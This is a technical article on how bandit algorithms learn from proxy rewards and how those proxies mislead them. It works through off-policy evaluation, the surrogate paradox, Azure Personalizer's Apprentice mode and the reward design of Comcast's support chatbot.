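# Reward choice and proxy misalignment in deployed bandit systems

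## How a bandit learns from a reward, and how a reward can mislead it

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results which to favour. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to spend money on each to find out which pays best. Research on the problem goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is a textbook on the work that followed. Companies now use bandit algorithms to pick news stories, notifications, discounts and podcasts. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, the payments firm Adyen and Expedia among the documented users of one recent method.

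After each choice, the algorithm needs a number called the reward, which someone has to define. The outcome the operator wants (the goal outcome) usually takes a long time to observe. A newspaper may want subscriptions that last three years, but it can't wait three years before it sends the next email. So it trains the system on a proxy reward, which arrives sooner, such as a click or the first month's revenue. Proxy misalignment occurs when the best option according to the proxy differs from the best option for the goal outcome, for at least some of the people the system serves. The algorithm then learns to choose the wrong option even though it is working as designed.

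### One round

In each round, a contextual bandit first observes a context x, which is information about the situation, such as how often a user opened the app last week and the time of day. It then picks an arm a, which is one of the available options, such as one of five message variants. Its policy is the rule that maps the context to an arm or to probabilities over arms. The system receives a reward, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and updates its estimate of how well that arm does in contexts like x. Only the estimates carry over to the next round, because the learner treats each decision as separate.

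*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes each round of a bandit problem as if the world drew a reward for every arm in advance, then revealed only the reward for the arm the system chose. A website that shows an advertisement learns whether the user clicked on it but nothing about the advertisements it didn't show. A spam filter in training gets more information, because the correct label on an email shows which answers would have been wrong. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor who observes the effects of only the treatments she prescribes, so her decisions shape the data she later learns from.

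A bandit has to explore, which means choosing arms partly at random, or at least partly to gain information. Suppose a system always sends the message with the best record so far. If the better of two messages happens to get no clicks in its first ten sends, the system drops it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

The usual measure of a bandit's performance is regret. In one round, regret is the expected reward of the best arm for that context minus the expected reward of the arm the system picked. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) defines the learner's aim as keeping the sum of regrets over all rounds small. If one message gets a click from 10% of people and another from 6%, each send of the weaker one loses 0.04 clicks in expectation, or 40 clicks over a thousand sends. The system that dropped the better message keeps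 losing clicks at this rate indefinitely, whereas a good algorithm sends the weaker message less and less often as data come in.

Upper-confidence-bound choice is one way to balance trying uncertain arms with using those that have done well. For each arm, the system adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimate of the reward, then picks the arm with the highest total. An arm's total can be high because it has done well or because the system has hardly tried it. Trying an arm shrinks its margin, so a bad arm's total soon falls below that of a better one.

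Thompson sampling uses chance instead. The system keeps a probability distribution over each arm's reward, based on the data so far. It draws one value per arm from those distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw, so each arm's chance of being picked is about equal to its probability of being the best, given the data. Some models have no convenient distribution to draw from. For these, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) refits the policy on many resampled copies of the data and gives each arm a probability equal to the share of copies in which it came out best.

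Regret, as defined here, is calculated from the reward the operator supplied, so a bandit trained on clicks can bring its regret close to zero while sales fall every week.

### Judging a new policy from old data

With the same data and context, upper-confidence-bound selection always picks the same arm. Thompson sampling chooses an arm randomly, with probabilities that the system can record. The recorded probability of the chosen arm is called the propensity. It allows an operator to use data collected under the old policy to estimate the reward a different policy would earn, which is called off-policy evaluation.

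The simplest method is inverse propensity weighting. Keep only the rounds in which the old system happened to choose the arm that the new policy would have chosen, divide each reward by its propensity, add up, and divide by the number of all rounds. Take an invented log of 1,000 users, half of them daily users and half lapsed. The old policy sent message B to daily users with probability 0.8 and to lapsed users with probability 0.2. So 400 daily users got B and 120 of them clicked; 100 lapsed users got B and 10 clicked. The raw click rate for B is 130 out of 500, or 26%, which is too rosy, because B went mostly to people who click a lot anyway. The weighted estimate for a policy that sends B to everyone is

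(120 / 0.8 + 10 / 0.2) / 1,000 = (150 + 50) / 1,000 = 20%.

That is the expected result for a population split evenly between daily users, 30% of whom click, and lapsed users, 10% of whom click. The method works only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every arm the new policy might choose. Its estimates are also noisy when that chance was small, because a single click on an arm with propensity 0.01 counts as a hundred clicks.

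One could instead fit a model q(x,a) that predicts the reward of any arm in any context, and average its predictions. This is less noisy, but it inherits whatever the model gets wrong. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the weighted data to correct it:

V = (1/n) Σ [ q(x_i, π(x_i)) + m_i · (r_i − q(x_i, a_i)) / p_i ]

Here π is the new policy, a_i, r_i and p_i are the arm, reward and propensity in the log for round i, and m_i is 1 if π would have chosen the logged arm and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model in the example wrongly predicts a 25% click rate on B for everybody. Daily users made 20 more clicks than predicted, and dividing by their propensity of 0.8 gives 25. Lapsed users made 15 fewer clicks than predicted, and dividing −15 by their propensity of 0.2 gives −75. The sum is −50, or −5 percentage points when spread over 1,000 users, which lowers the estimate from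 25% to the correct 20%. If the model had been right about both groups, the corrections would have been zero, and wrong propensities would have done no harm.

Dudík and colleagues show that, with a fixed logging policy, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of the model's error times the relative error in the propensities, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. They tested the estimate on nine public classification datasets, recast so that only one answer per example got a score. The model alone was badly biased. Because the propensities were known exactly, weighting alone and the doubly robust estimate were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate varied less around the true value.

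This arithmetic applies to any number in the reward column, so if the column holds clicks, the operator gets a good estimate of clicks.

### What a proxy can cost

Write r(x,a) for the expected proxy reward when a person with context x gets arm a, and g(x,a) for the expected goal outcome. Let a_r be the best arm under r in a given context, and a* the best arm under g. A bandit that has learned r perfectly picks a_r everywhere, and compared with the best possible policy it loses

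E[ g(x, a*) − g(x, a_r) ],

where the average runs over contexts. Yang and colleagues derive the same expression for rewards that come from a prediction. This loss is separate from regret. More traffic makes regret per round smaller and leaves this loss where it was.

If r and g put the same arm first in every context, then a_r and a* are the same, every term in the formula is zero, and the proxy causes no loss, even if it is badly wrong about how much better one arm is than another. Yang and colleagues make the same point in terms of treatment effects. A bias in the estimated difference between two arms does no harm unless it flips the sign of that difference.

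Adding to r any function h(x) of the context alone also leaves the final policy unchanged, though it can make the rewards noisier and slow the learning. In a given context, h(x) raises or lowers every arm's reward by the same amount, so the top arm stays on top. If regular customers open nearly everything and newcomers open nearly nothing, that difference alone doesn't make opens a bad proxy.

Operators often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the goal across people, but that correlation can come entirely from h(x). For example, loyal customers open more messages and buy more, whichever message they get. The correlation may then be very high but provide no information about which message to send.

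What if r does make mistakes about arms, but small ones? Suppose r and g are in the same units and never differ by more than e. In any context the loss splits into three pieces:

g(x,a*) − g(x,a_r) = [g(x,a*) − r(x,a*)] + [r(x,a*) − r(x,a_r)] + [r(x,a_r) − g(x,a_r)]

The outer brackets are at most e each, and the middle one is at most zero because a_r is by definition the arm with the highest r. So the loss is at most 2e. It can reach 2e. Suppose one message actually sells to 5% of people and another to 3%. If the proxy is off by one point in opposite directions, both look like 4%, and the system may settle on the worse one. If an arm beats all others by more than 2e, a proxy with error e will still pick it. When arms are closer together than that, the proxy may well pick the wrong one, but the loss is small. Since h(x) can be chosen freely, r only has to be within e of g after subtracting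 the best h(x).

I would not rely too heavily on this bound in practice. Computing e requires measurements of g for every arm, and the operator wanted a proxy because those measurements were lacking.

### The surrogate paradox

In this invented example, the proxy passes the usual check. An online shop sends message A to 1,000 people and message B to another 1,000. The shop wants sales, but it rewards the bandit when someone opens a message.

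| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People who open | 200 | 100 |
| Buyers among those who open | 8 (4%) | 12 (12%) |
| Buyers among those who don't | 2 of 800 (0.25%) | 8 of 900 (0.9%) |
| Buyers in total | 10 | 20 |

A gets twice as many opens as B but half the sales, so a bandit rewarded for opens learns to send the worse message. An analyst who looked at either column alone would still conclude that opens are a good sign of sales, because under both messages people who open are more than ten times as likely to buy as people who don't. Perhaps A has a teasing subject line that attracts the curious, while B names the product and the price. Fewer people would then open B, but those who did would be serious, and a few would buy without opening it.

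Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox. "Surrogate" is the medical word for a proxy, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome a trial is about. They concluded that knowing that a treatment improves the surrogate, and that the surrogate goes with a better outcome, is not enough to tell whether the treatment improves or worsens the outcome. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, points out that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

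*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the real case of a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, heart rhythm disturbances associated with cardiac death. Follow-up trials found that the drug significantly raised the risk of cardiac death. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this surrogate paradox for bandits in simulated data. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of +0.77 across individual cases, yet the policy that maximised the proxy settled on the worst arm and achieved half the goal outcome of random choice.

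The classic criterion for a safe surrogate comes from the biostatistician Ross Prentice. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) requires that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. To make this workable, he requires that the surrogate predict the outcome and that, given the surrogate, the outcome not depend any further on the treatment. In a bandit, this means that once the context and the early signal are known, knowing which arm a person got should not help predict the goal any further.

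The shop clearly fails this condition. Among people who open, 4% buy under A and 12% under B, so the message matters a great deal even after accounting for opening. Calibrating opens to sales wouldn't fix the problem. Across both messages, 20 of 300 openers buy, as do 10 of the 1,700 others. If the shop uses those rates to predict sales from opens, it gets about 18 sales for A and 12 for B, when the real numbers are 10 and 20. The prediction is right on average, but it is about eight sales too high for A and eight too low for B, so it still favours A.

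Prentice also states that a surrogate is valid only for the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but is unlikely to be valid for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, if an operator checks a proxy on five messages and then adds a sixth of a new kind, the check does not strictly cover the sixth.

For a bandit's purposes, this condition is neither quite necessary nor quite sufficient. It isn't necessary because the bandit only has to identify the best arm, and a proxy can be good enough for that even when the arms also affect the goal in ways that bypass the proxy. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people who plan medical trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice, surely in part because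 they are so strict.

Prentice's condition also isn't sufficient, which is easier to miss. It is enough for a yes-or-no signal that goes with a better outcome in every context, because more signal then means more of the goal. With a graded signal, it can fail. Suppose that anyone who listens to a podcast for at least a minute has a 10% chance of subscribing, however long they listen, and nobody else subscribes. Podcast C gets half of its audience to listen for 10 minutes, and podcast D gets a tenth of its audience to listen for 100. Prentice's condition holds because, given the minutes listened, the choice of podcast makes no further difference to subscriptions. But D averages 10 minutes per person to C's 5, while only 1% of its audience subscribes, compared with 5% of C's. A valid test shows that the arms differ, but the bandit also has to know which is better. Rewarding the predicted goal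 instead of the raw minutes does help here. This is the idea behind the surrogate index, which predicts the goal outcome from several early outcomes.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In a bandit, the mechanism is fairly concrete. The operator picks the proxy by looking at data from the baseline policy, the rule or human practice that made the choices before. Training then moves traffic towards the arms with the highest r, and an arm can have a high r because g is high or because r overstates g. If fifty messages all sell equally well, training moves traffic towards the one whose opens most overstate its sales.

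### Where the error comes from

The simplest kind of error is a wrong target, as when the shop rewards opens. Waiting for more data doesn't fix this, because after a year the shop would still be measuring only opens, so the operator has to reward something else.

A reward can also mislead a bandit by measuring the right quantity too early. A discount lowers revenue in the weeks it runs and earns the money back, if it ever does, from people who stay on afterwards, so a reward based on first-month revenue includes the cost but misses the benefit. Waiting would fix the error but slow down learning. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), who worked on podcast recommendation at Spotify, describe this in *Impatient Bandits* as a choice between speed of learning and alignment with the long-term outcome. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, even a short delay means the system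 makes an enormous number of decisions before it learns anything from the last ones. What counts as too early also depends on how often the operator makes decisions. Yang and colleagues call an outcome long-term if it arrives after the next decision is due, so for a firm with one campaign a year, three-year revenue is a long-term outcome but one-year revenue is not.

A one-step learner also ignores how its choices affect later decisions, even when its reward is the right quantity and arrives on time. Suppose each notification earns a few clicks but also brings the user slightly closer to muting the app. The bandit credits each notification with its own clicks. When the user mutes the app, the system loses the clicks that later notifications could have earned, but those rounds never take place, so the bandit doesn't count the loss against any arm. Zhang and colleagues note that one line of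 work on recommender systems goes beyond bandits to algorithms that account for how a recommendation today affects the same user's engagement later. These algorithms use reinforcement learning over many steps. Foster and Rakhlin call the theory of exploration essentially complete for single decisions, at least for the worst-case questions they ask, but still a frontier for long sequences. This may be one reason why operators accept the one-step simplification.

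A reward with a long window captures some of what the one-step view leaves out. If the reward is a user's total engagement over the following two months, the muting lowers it. But the muting equally lowers the reward of every notification the user got shortly before, including harmless ones, and the size of the drop depends on how many notifications the policy in use during those two months would otherwise have sent.

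## Azure Personalizer: copying an existing system's choices

Azure Personalizer was a Microsoft cloud service that ran contextual bandits for other companies' websites and apps. In Online mode, the bandit made the decisions and learned from a reward. In Apprentice mode, the customer's existing system kept making the decisions and the bandit learned to predict them, so agreement with those decisions was a proxy for whatever the operator wanted them to achieve. This proxy is easy to collect and available immediately, and users don't notice the training, but a bandit can match the existing system perfectly even when that system's decisions are bad.

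### From MSN's home page to a cloud service

Personalizer grew out of a Microsoft Research system called the Decision Service. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) explain that they built it because mistakes in data collection kept recurring in earlier one-off bandit projects. MSN, Microsoft's news site, was an early user. Editors selected and ranked a few dozen articles, the bandit chose which to put in the most prominent slot, and the reward was a click within ten minutes.

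In an A/B test against the editors' order, the click rate rose by more than 25% over two weeks on one part of the home page, and by 5.3% on another part with ten times the traffic. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded that clicks were aligned with MSN's longer-term goals in this case. But two weeks is a short time in which to see whether readers stop visiting. The bandit also chose only among articles that editors had already picked, so the worst clickbait presumably never reached it. The result may not carry over to a site that lets a click-trained bandit choose from all its content.

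MSN made the system its default for logged-in users in early 2016. By 2017 Microsoft was selling a version called the Custom Decision Service, which Agarwal and Langford said a developer could add to a site with a few lines of code. That pilot then became the preview release of Personalizer, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The same page lists six trials of the technology and reports four of the results as gains in click rate, including a 30% gain over the editors' suggested order at the website Complex. The learning ran on Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source library, according to Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer*.

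Microsoft stopped customers from creating new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023. A notice in Microsoft Azure's *Updates Archives* (2023) gave 1 October 2026 as the closing date, and the service appears to have closed as planned. In mid-October, Mynavi News' *Microsoft製品が相次ぎサポート終了、10月・11月の対象製品一覧と終了日* (2026), a Japanese roundup of Microsoft products reaching the end of support, listed Personalizer as discontinued on 1 October. The roundup relies on Microsoft's published schedule, so it is not quite an independent check. Microsoft advised customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source project.

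### Rank and Reward

Microsoft's *How Personalizer works* describes two calls that an application made to Personalizer, Rank and Reward. In the Rank call, the application sent the context, such as the user's device and the time of day, and a list of possible actions with a description of each. The service usually returned the action its model rated best, but it explored in a share of calls set by the customer. The application then showed the returned action, scored what happened next with a formula the customer had written, and sent the score, normally between 0 and 1, in a Reward call.

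The customer also set a reward wait time, the period in which the service would accept a score for a decision. If no score came in time, the service recorded a default reward, usually 0. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* says that the service logged late scores but did not train on them. Microsoft's technical reference *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.1* gives the allowed range for the wait as five seconds to two days.

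Customers therefore could not reward a subscription kept for three years, or even a purchase made after a week's thought. They could have sent a prediction of the long-term result instead, if two days of data were enough to make one. Microsoft described a well-built reward as a "short-term proxy" for a business goal.

The wait is fixed because some arms get their rewards faster than others. If the model trained on each click as it arrived, articles that attract quick clicks would temporarily look better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error in a day of MSN data by moving the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest. The resulting policy scored 1.3 times as high in training as on test data.

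A fixed wait removes this bias only for results that arrive before it ends. Suppose a shop waits one hour. A cheap pair of headphones sells to 3% of the people who see it, all within the hour. An expensive pair sells to 1% within the hour and to another 4% over the following week. The bandit learns to show the cheap pair, although the expensive pair sells to more people over the full week.

### Learning by imitation

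In Apprentice mode, the application put its own choice first in the list of actions, and the Rank call always returned that choice. The model learned to predict this choice from the features. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* states that Reward calls had no effect on training, although the service logged them to show customers how well their existing logic was performing. Microsoft's overview of the mode contradicts this by describing learning "by observing the rewards" of the default action. The first account is more believable, because the rest of the overview also describes a model that learns to match choices.

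According to the overview, customers were to switch to Online mode once the model matched their existing logic 60–80% of the time. Two other pages, including Microsoft's *Configure learning behavior*, gave the figure as 75–85%. Customers could also replay old records through the service, and Microsoft estimated that they might need about 50,000 historical events to reach a 60–80% match.

Copying the existing system first spares users the poor choices an untrained model would make. How long those choices would stay poor depends mostly on traffic. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a day of MSN data, the learned policy overtook the editors' order after 65,000 interactions, which takes about a minute at a thousand requests a second. A shop with 500 visitors a day would need more than four months to collect that many. But it may well have records of 50,000 past decisions, and a model can learn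 to copy those without trying anything new on customers.

Imitation also tests the features. If a shop's rule is to show umbrellas when it rains and the model can't learn to copy that rule, the weather data are probably missing or garbled, and it's better to discover this before launch.

A high matching rate is less informative. If the old system shows the same banner to 80% of visitors, a model that shows that banner to everyone matches it 80% of the time without using any features. An operator should at least compare the matching rate with how often the old system makes its most common choice.

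### Is the baseline a ceiling?

Microsoft says that in Apprentice mode the model can approximate the average reward of the existing logic but never exceed it. This is trivially true while the mode is running, because users see only the baseline's choices. A perfect copy would also earn exactly what the baseline earns. But customers switch on a model that matches the baseline perhaps 80% of the time, and whether it earns more or less than the baseline depends on its choices in the other 20%.

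Take an invented baseline that earns 0.10 per view in every context, and two copies that each match it 80% of the time.

| | Matches the baseline | Value of the arms it picks otherwise | Reward per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 80% | 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.088 |
| Second copy | 80% | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.11 |

The matching rate does not measure how much reward a copy earns. The first copy earns 12% less than the baseline, and the second earns 10% more. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, a copy with an 80% match could in principle earn anything from 0.08 to 0.28 here.

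Training also does not favor the better copy, because a mismatch counts as an error whether the arm is worth 0.04 or 0.15. If training continued until both copies matched the baseline everywhere, the first would gain 0.012 per view and the second would lose 0.01.

Personalizer also displayed the average reward that the model "would potentially have reached", and the ratio of that figure to the baseline's. But users saw only the baseline's choices, so there were no data on what a different choice would have earned. Off-policy evaluation can't estimate those rewards, because the baseline had zero probability of choosing the other arms. Microsoft calls one of the metrics "rewards imitated", which suggests that the model was credited with the baseline's reward when the two agreed and with nothing when they differed. If so, both copies in the example would score 0.08 out of 0.10, or 80%, and no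 copy could score above 100%, which may be where the idea of a ceiling came from.

Microsoft warns in the overview that Apprentice mode is not an effective way to measure how much Personalizer could improve rewards or business results. A customer who took an 80% match with the existing system's choices to mean 80% of the benefit misread the match rate.

### What a copy picks up

A copy differs from the baseline where it can't predict the baseline's choice, and this can be good or bad. Suppose faulty code makes the baseline show a random product on one request in ten. No model can predict the random product, so the copy shows the usual one and probably does better.

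The baseline can also be hard to predict because it draws on knowledge that the model lacks. Microsoft gives the example of news and entertainment sites where editors pick the lead item. Editors use what they know about the wider world, and their reasons may have nothing to do with the recorded features, so Apprentice mode may have trouble predicting their choices. For example, an editor might move a weather story to the top because a storm will reach the city tonight. If the features identify it only as a weather story, and weather stories usually run near the bottom, the model leaves it there. The matching rate counts this as a mismatch, just as it does when the model doesn't copy a choice caused by faulty code.

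Microsoft advises asking the editors what influences their choices and adding those factors as features, such as whether a particular celebrity is often in the news. This works when editors can explain their reasons and someone can record them in time. Otherwise, Microsoft suggests trying Online mode for a while or in an A/B test, then comparing the results with the editors' choices.

The copy also learns the old system's regular mistakes, because they are easy to predict. If a shop's old rule shows hearing aids to everyone over sixty and hardly anyone clicks, a good copy does the same. Rewards play no part in the training, so the copy treats even choices that repeatedly failed as examples to follow. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a blog post announcing the Decision Service, describes a similar failure in learning systems that ignore how past decisions shaped their data. Such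 systems can become very good at predicting what a site showed, but the operator needs to know what it should have shown.

### Switching to the reward

In Online mode, the bandit can correct such mistakes because it tries alternatives and observes their rewards. It can also stop making choices that the operator wanted to keep.

Suppose a shop's staff never put wine adverts on pages that sell children's toys. The old system had no reward, so they never wrote this rule into one. A model in Apprentice mode learns the pattern from their choices. Then the shop switches to Online mode and rewards clicks. Parents shopping for toys click on wine adverts, so the bandit learns to put them on toy pages.

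Exploration would break the rule even sooner. Microsoft says some customers may benefit from starting with 30% exploration and reducing it later. If the service spreads that evenly over ten actions, the wine advert appears on 3% of toy pages from the start, however well the model copied the staff. This example is a deduction from how the two modes work, not a reported incident. But it follows from an assumption that Agarwal and Langford state, that the reward summarises all the relevant feedback about an action.

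The shop could prevent this by leaving wine out of the list it sends with each Rank call from a toy page, which keeps the rule outside the reward. Similarly, MSN's editors could override the bandit by locking a slot, for example for breaking news.

If editors override the bandit and the log records their article as the bandit's choice, the propensity beside it belongs to a different article. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by overriding 10% of the choices in the training data, and the resulting policy looked three times as good in training as it did on test data. Personalizer had "inactive events" for cases where the user might never see the bandit's choice. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology*, an application could discard these events without affecting the model.

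A change of settings could also erase what the model had copied. Changing the exploration share or the reward wait time reset the model and retrained it on the last two days of data. A customer who reduced exploration a week after going online would presumably have lost most of what the model learned in Apprentice mode, except where recent choices still reflected it.

Once Personalizer was online, the customer again had to choose a reward. Microsoft warned that rewarding the percentage of a video watched would probably favour short videos. Watching almost all of a one-minute clip might score 0.9, while watching thirty minutes of an hour-long documentary would score 0.5. Rewarding shares on social media could favour inflammatory posts.

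Microsoft also suggested that a customer might return to Apprentice mode for a while if rewards dipped. This is a sensible response to a fault that lowers the reward, since users see the old system's choices again. It doesn't help with proxy misalignment, which may not lower the reward.

To catch that, an operator has to measure something other than the reward. Microsoft recommended A/B tests for this, but only in Online mode, because in Apprentice mode both groups would see the same choices. In its example, a shop uses Personalizer to change the page layout, which gets more users to check out earlier. The test would show whether this reduces total revenue per transaction.

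Microsoft poses this as a question and reports no result, but the answer could be yes. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each layout, and the reward is a checkout within an hour. Under the old layout, 50 people check out and spend $60 each, or $3,000 in all. The new layout hurries people past the extras, so 60 check out but spend only $45 each, or $2,700 in all. The average reward rises by 20% while revenue falls by 10%.

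Revenue per transaction can mislead too. If 70 people had checked out at $45, revenue per transaction would still be down by a quarter, but the shop would have taken $3,150, more than before. Revenue per visitor is the better measure here. An A/B test can also follow visitors for months, well beyond the two days Personalizer allowed for a reward.

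## Comcast's support assistant: a stand-in for abandoned sessions

Comcast, an American cable and internet company, runs a support chatbot called the Xfinity Assistant. When a customer opens it, a contextual bandit chooses one of three arms: a card offering to troubleshoot internet service, a card offering to troubleshoot TV service, or no card. Rome, Chen and colleagues (2021) call the last arm the null action in *Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot*. They wanted to lower the abandon rate, the share of sessions in which the customer leaves before clicking a card or typing a question.

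The context is mostly telemetry from the customer's equipment, such as reboots, Wi-Fi signal strength and counts of about 750 kinds of error message. TV errors were rare, so at first the TV card appeared much less often than the internet card.

### Why not reward the abandon rate?

Comcast could tell almost at once whether a customer had left, but the signal was noisy because people also open the assistant to ask about a bill, and whether they stay may have nothing to do with a card. When Rome and colleagues tried rewards based on the abandon rate alone, many of the models almost never showed a card, and the others failed to improve the business metrics in tests.

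The project also began with only about 30,000 data points a month. Suppose 30% of customers leave and a card lowers that to 29%. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting the difference takes about 34,000 sessions in each group, or more than two months of traffic. Such a test measures only the card's average effect, but the bandit has to learn which customers to show a card to.

Rewarding clicks alone creates the opposite problem because it favors showing a card over showing none. The null action has no card to click, so its reward is always zero, while any card has some chance of a higher reward. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with Twitter's push notifications. A system that counts only the immediate response sends everything. One way to avoid this is to reward something that can happen under every arm. *Multi-objective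 Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts a user's visits until the next decision, whether or not the system sends a notification.

### The reward, session by session

Rome and colleagues settled on a blend of clicks and exits. They set its two parameters, α and λ, to 0.25 and 0.9 by trial and error.

| Example session | Reward |
|---|---|
| The customer gets the internet card and clicks it | 1 |
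| The customer gets the internet card, ignores it and types a question about a bill | −λ = −0.9 |
| The customer gets no card and types a question about a bill | 0 |
| The customer gets no card and asks for help with a broken connection | −1 |
| The customer leaves from the launch page, with or without a card | −α = −0.25 |

The −1 penalizes a missed chance to help, and the −0.9 discourages useless cards. The −0.25 is meant to encourage the bandit to step in when a customer would otherwise leave.

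The abandon rate counts a typed question as a success and an exit as a failure. But the bandit's reward is 0, −0.9 or −1 for a typed question and −0.25 for an exit. So if the bandit has shown a card that the customer won't click, it gets a higher reward when the customer leaves than when the customer types a question.

This can put the arms in the wrong order. Take 100 invented customers in the same context:

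| | Leave | Click the card | Ask about something else | Start troubleshooting unprompted | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 30 | – | 60 | 10 | −17.5 |
| Internet card | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | −39 |
| TV card | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | −38.5 |

The internet card keeps the most customers but gets the lowest reward. The TV card drives away 20 more people than showing no card, yet it scores slightly better than the internet card. Raising α to 1 would put the internet card ahead of the TV card, at −54 against −76, but showing no card would still score highest, at −40. Rome and colleagues report no such case, but it follows from their published reward.

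### The value of showing nothing

The value of the null action depends on what people do unprompted, which can vary a lot for reasons the system doesn't observe. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) deals with this in HeartSteps, a study that sent people activity suggestions and used their step count over the next 30 minutes as the reward. People also walk without a suggestion, and the amount changes over time. At Comcast, customers on the web chat needed troubleshooting more often than customers on other channels. Rome and colleagues struggled to improve their models until they added the channel as a feature.

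A small change in the reward can also flip the policy between showing a card to almost everyone and showing it to almost no one. Suppose, for simplicity, that cards don't affect who leaves. Among those who stay, a share t has a fault. These customers click the right card if they get it and start troubleshooting by themselves if they don't. Per customer who stays, a card earns t − λ(1 − t) and no card earns −t, so the card wins when

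t > λ / (2 + λ).

The threshold is 31% when λ is 0.9 and 20% when λ is 0.5. If most customers have a t between 20% and 31%, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the bandit go from showing hardly any cards to showing them to nearly everyone, even though the customers haven't changed. The abandon rate played no part in setting the threshold.

### Collecting the data

The team first tried to evaluate new models on logs from its production policy, which always chose the arm with the highest predicted reward. Those logs contain no randomness, and the estimates were badly biased. The team then tried ε-greedy exploration, which picked an arm at random in 5% of sessions and followed the usual policy in the rest. If the random picks cover all three arms, each unfavoured arm has a propensity below 2%, and a session with such an arm gets a weight of about sixty. The team capped these weights, which also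 adds bias, and the estimates came out far too high. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) reports similar trouble at Microsoft and recommends exploring among plausible options instead.

Rome and colleagues then built a separate policy for exploration. They trained three small classifiers to predict, from telemetry, what a customer's first typed message would be about. Two predicted internet trouble, one from error logs and the other from Wi-Fi readings, and the third predicted TV trouble. The three yes-or-no predictions divided sessions into at most eight groups, and the team set the probability of each arm by hand for each group. They usually trained new models on data from this policy and evaluated them on data from another policy that chose arms uniformly at random.

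The random policy also helped the team find an error in how the system recorded sessions, because one action appeared in the logs three times as often as the others. Such checks did not catch another fault, which showed some customers two notifications at once. The team learned of it only when a researcher opened the assistant to troubleshoot their own service.

Exploration raised the abandon rate. Over two weeks in late 2019, with about 700,000 users, the rate was 56% higher under the random policy than under the production policy, 31% higher under the hand-built exploration policy and 5% higher under ε-greedy. Rome and colleagues give no intervals, but the random policy received 5% of the traffic, or roughly 35,000 users, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The abandon rate evidently responds to cards, and its noise is a problem mainly when two sensible policies differ only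 slightly.

### How accurate were the offline estimates?

In October 2019 the team ran a two-week A/B test of two models, A and B, and compared their actual click rates with estimates from earlier logs.

| Source of the earlier logs | Error for model A | Error for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| Hand-built exploration policy | +1.5% | +3.2% |
| Production policy, no randomness | +4.2% | +15.0% |

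These estimates use self-normalised weighting, which divides the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of sessions. Plain inverse propensity weighting gave estimates between 42% and 91% too low. The error seems to come from the denominator, which more data wouldn't have fixed, although Rome and colleagues attribute it to high variance. To estimate clicks per card, they kept only the sessions in which the logging policy had shown a card. The random policy chose each arm with probability 1/3, so each session that matched the new model had a weight of 3. Model A had about 2,000 matches, so its weights add up to about 6,000. Plain weighting divided the weighted clicks by all 65,582 logged cards instead, which should make the estimate about 91% too low, as it was. For model B, the same arithmetic predicts an estimate 80% too low, which also matches their result.

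Self-normalised estimates still had a standard deviation of 0.011 in resampled data from about 20,000 sessions with cards, so a 95% interval reaches about two percentage points either side. Comcast keeps the click rate secret, so it's hard to say whether two points is a lot. These checks also cover only clicks, not whether customers leave.

### Changing the predictions after training

Even with the blended reward, training often produced models that the team would not release. Rome and colleagues compared three training methods offline. A model fitted directly to the rewards doubled the logging policy's click rate but showed cards in only about 5% of sessions. Weighting the errors by inverse propensity gave a 60% gain, with cards in 14% of sessions. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of the arms directly, showed cards in 0.4% of sessions. Its estimated gain of 72% is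 very unreliable because it was based on the equivalent of 14 sessions.

Their remedy, which they named Post-Hoc Reward Distribution Hacking, leaves the trained model alone and changes the numbers it produces:

1. Train a bandit model that predicts a reward for each arm.
2. Add a constant γ to the predicted reward of the null action, in every context. A negative γ makes cards more frequent.
3. For many values of γ, estimate offline the click rate and the share of sessions with a card.
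4. Plot the two against each other and pick the γ with the best trade-off by eye.
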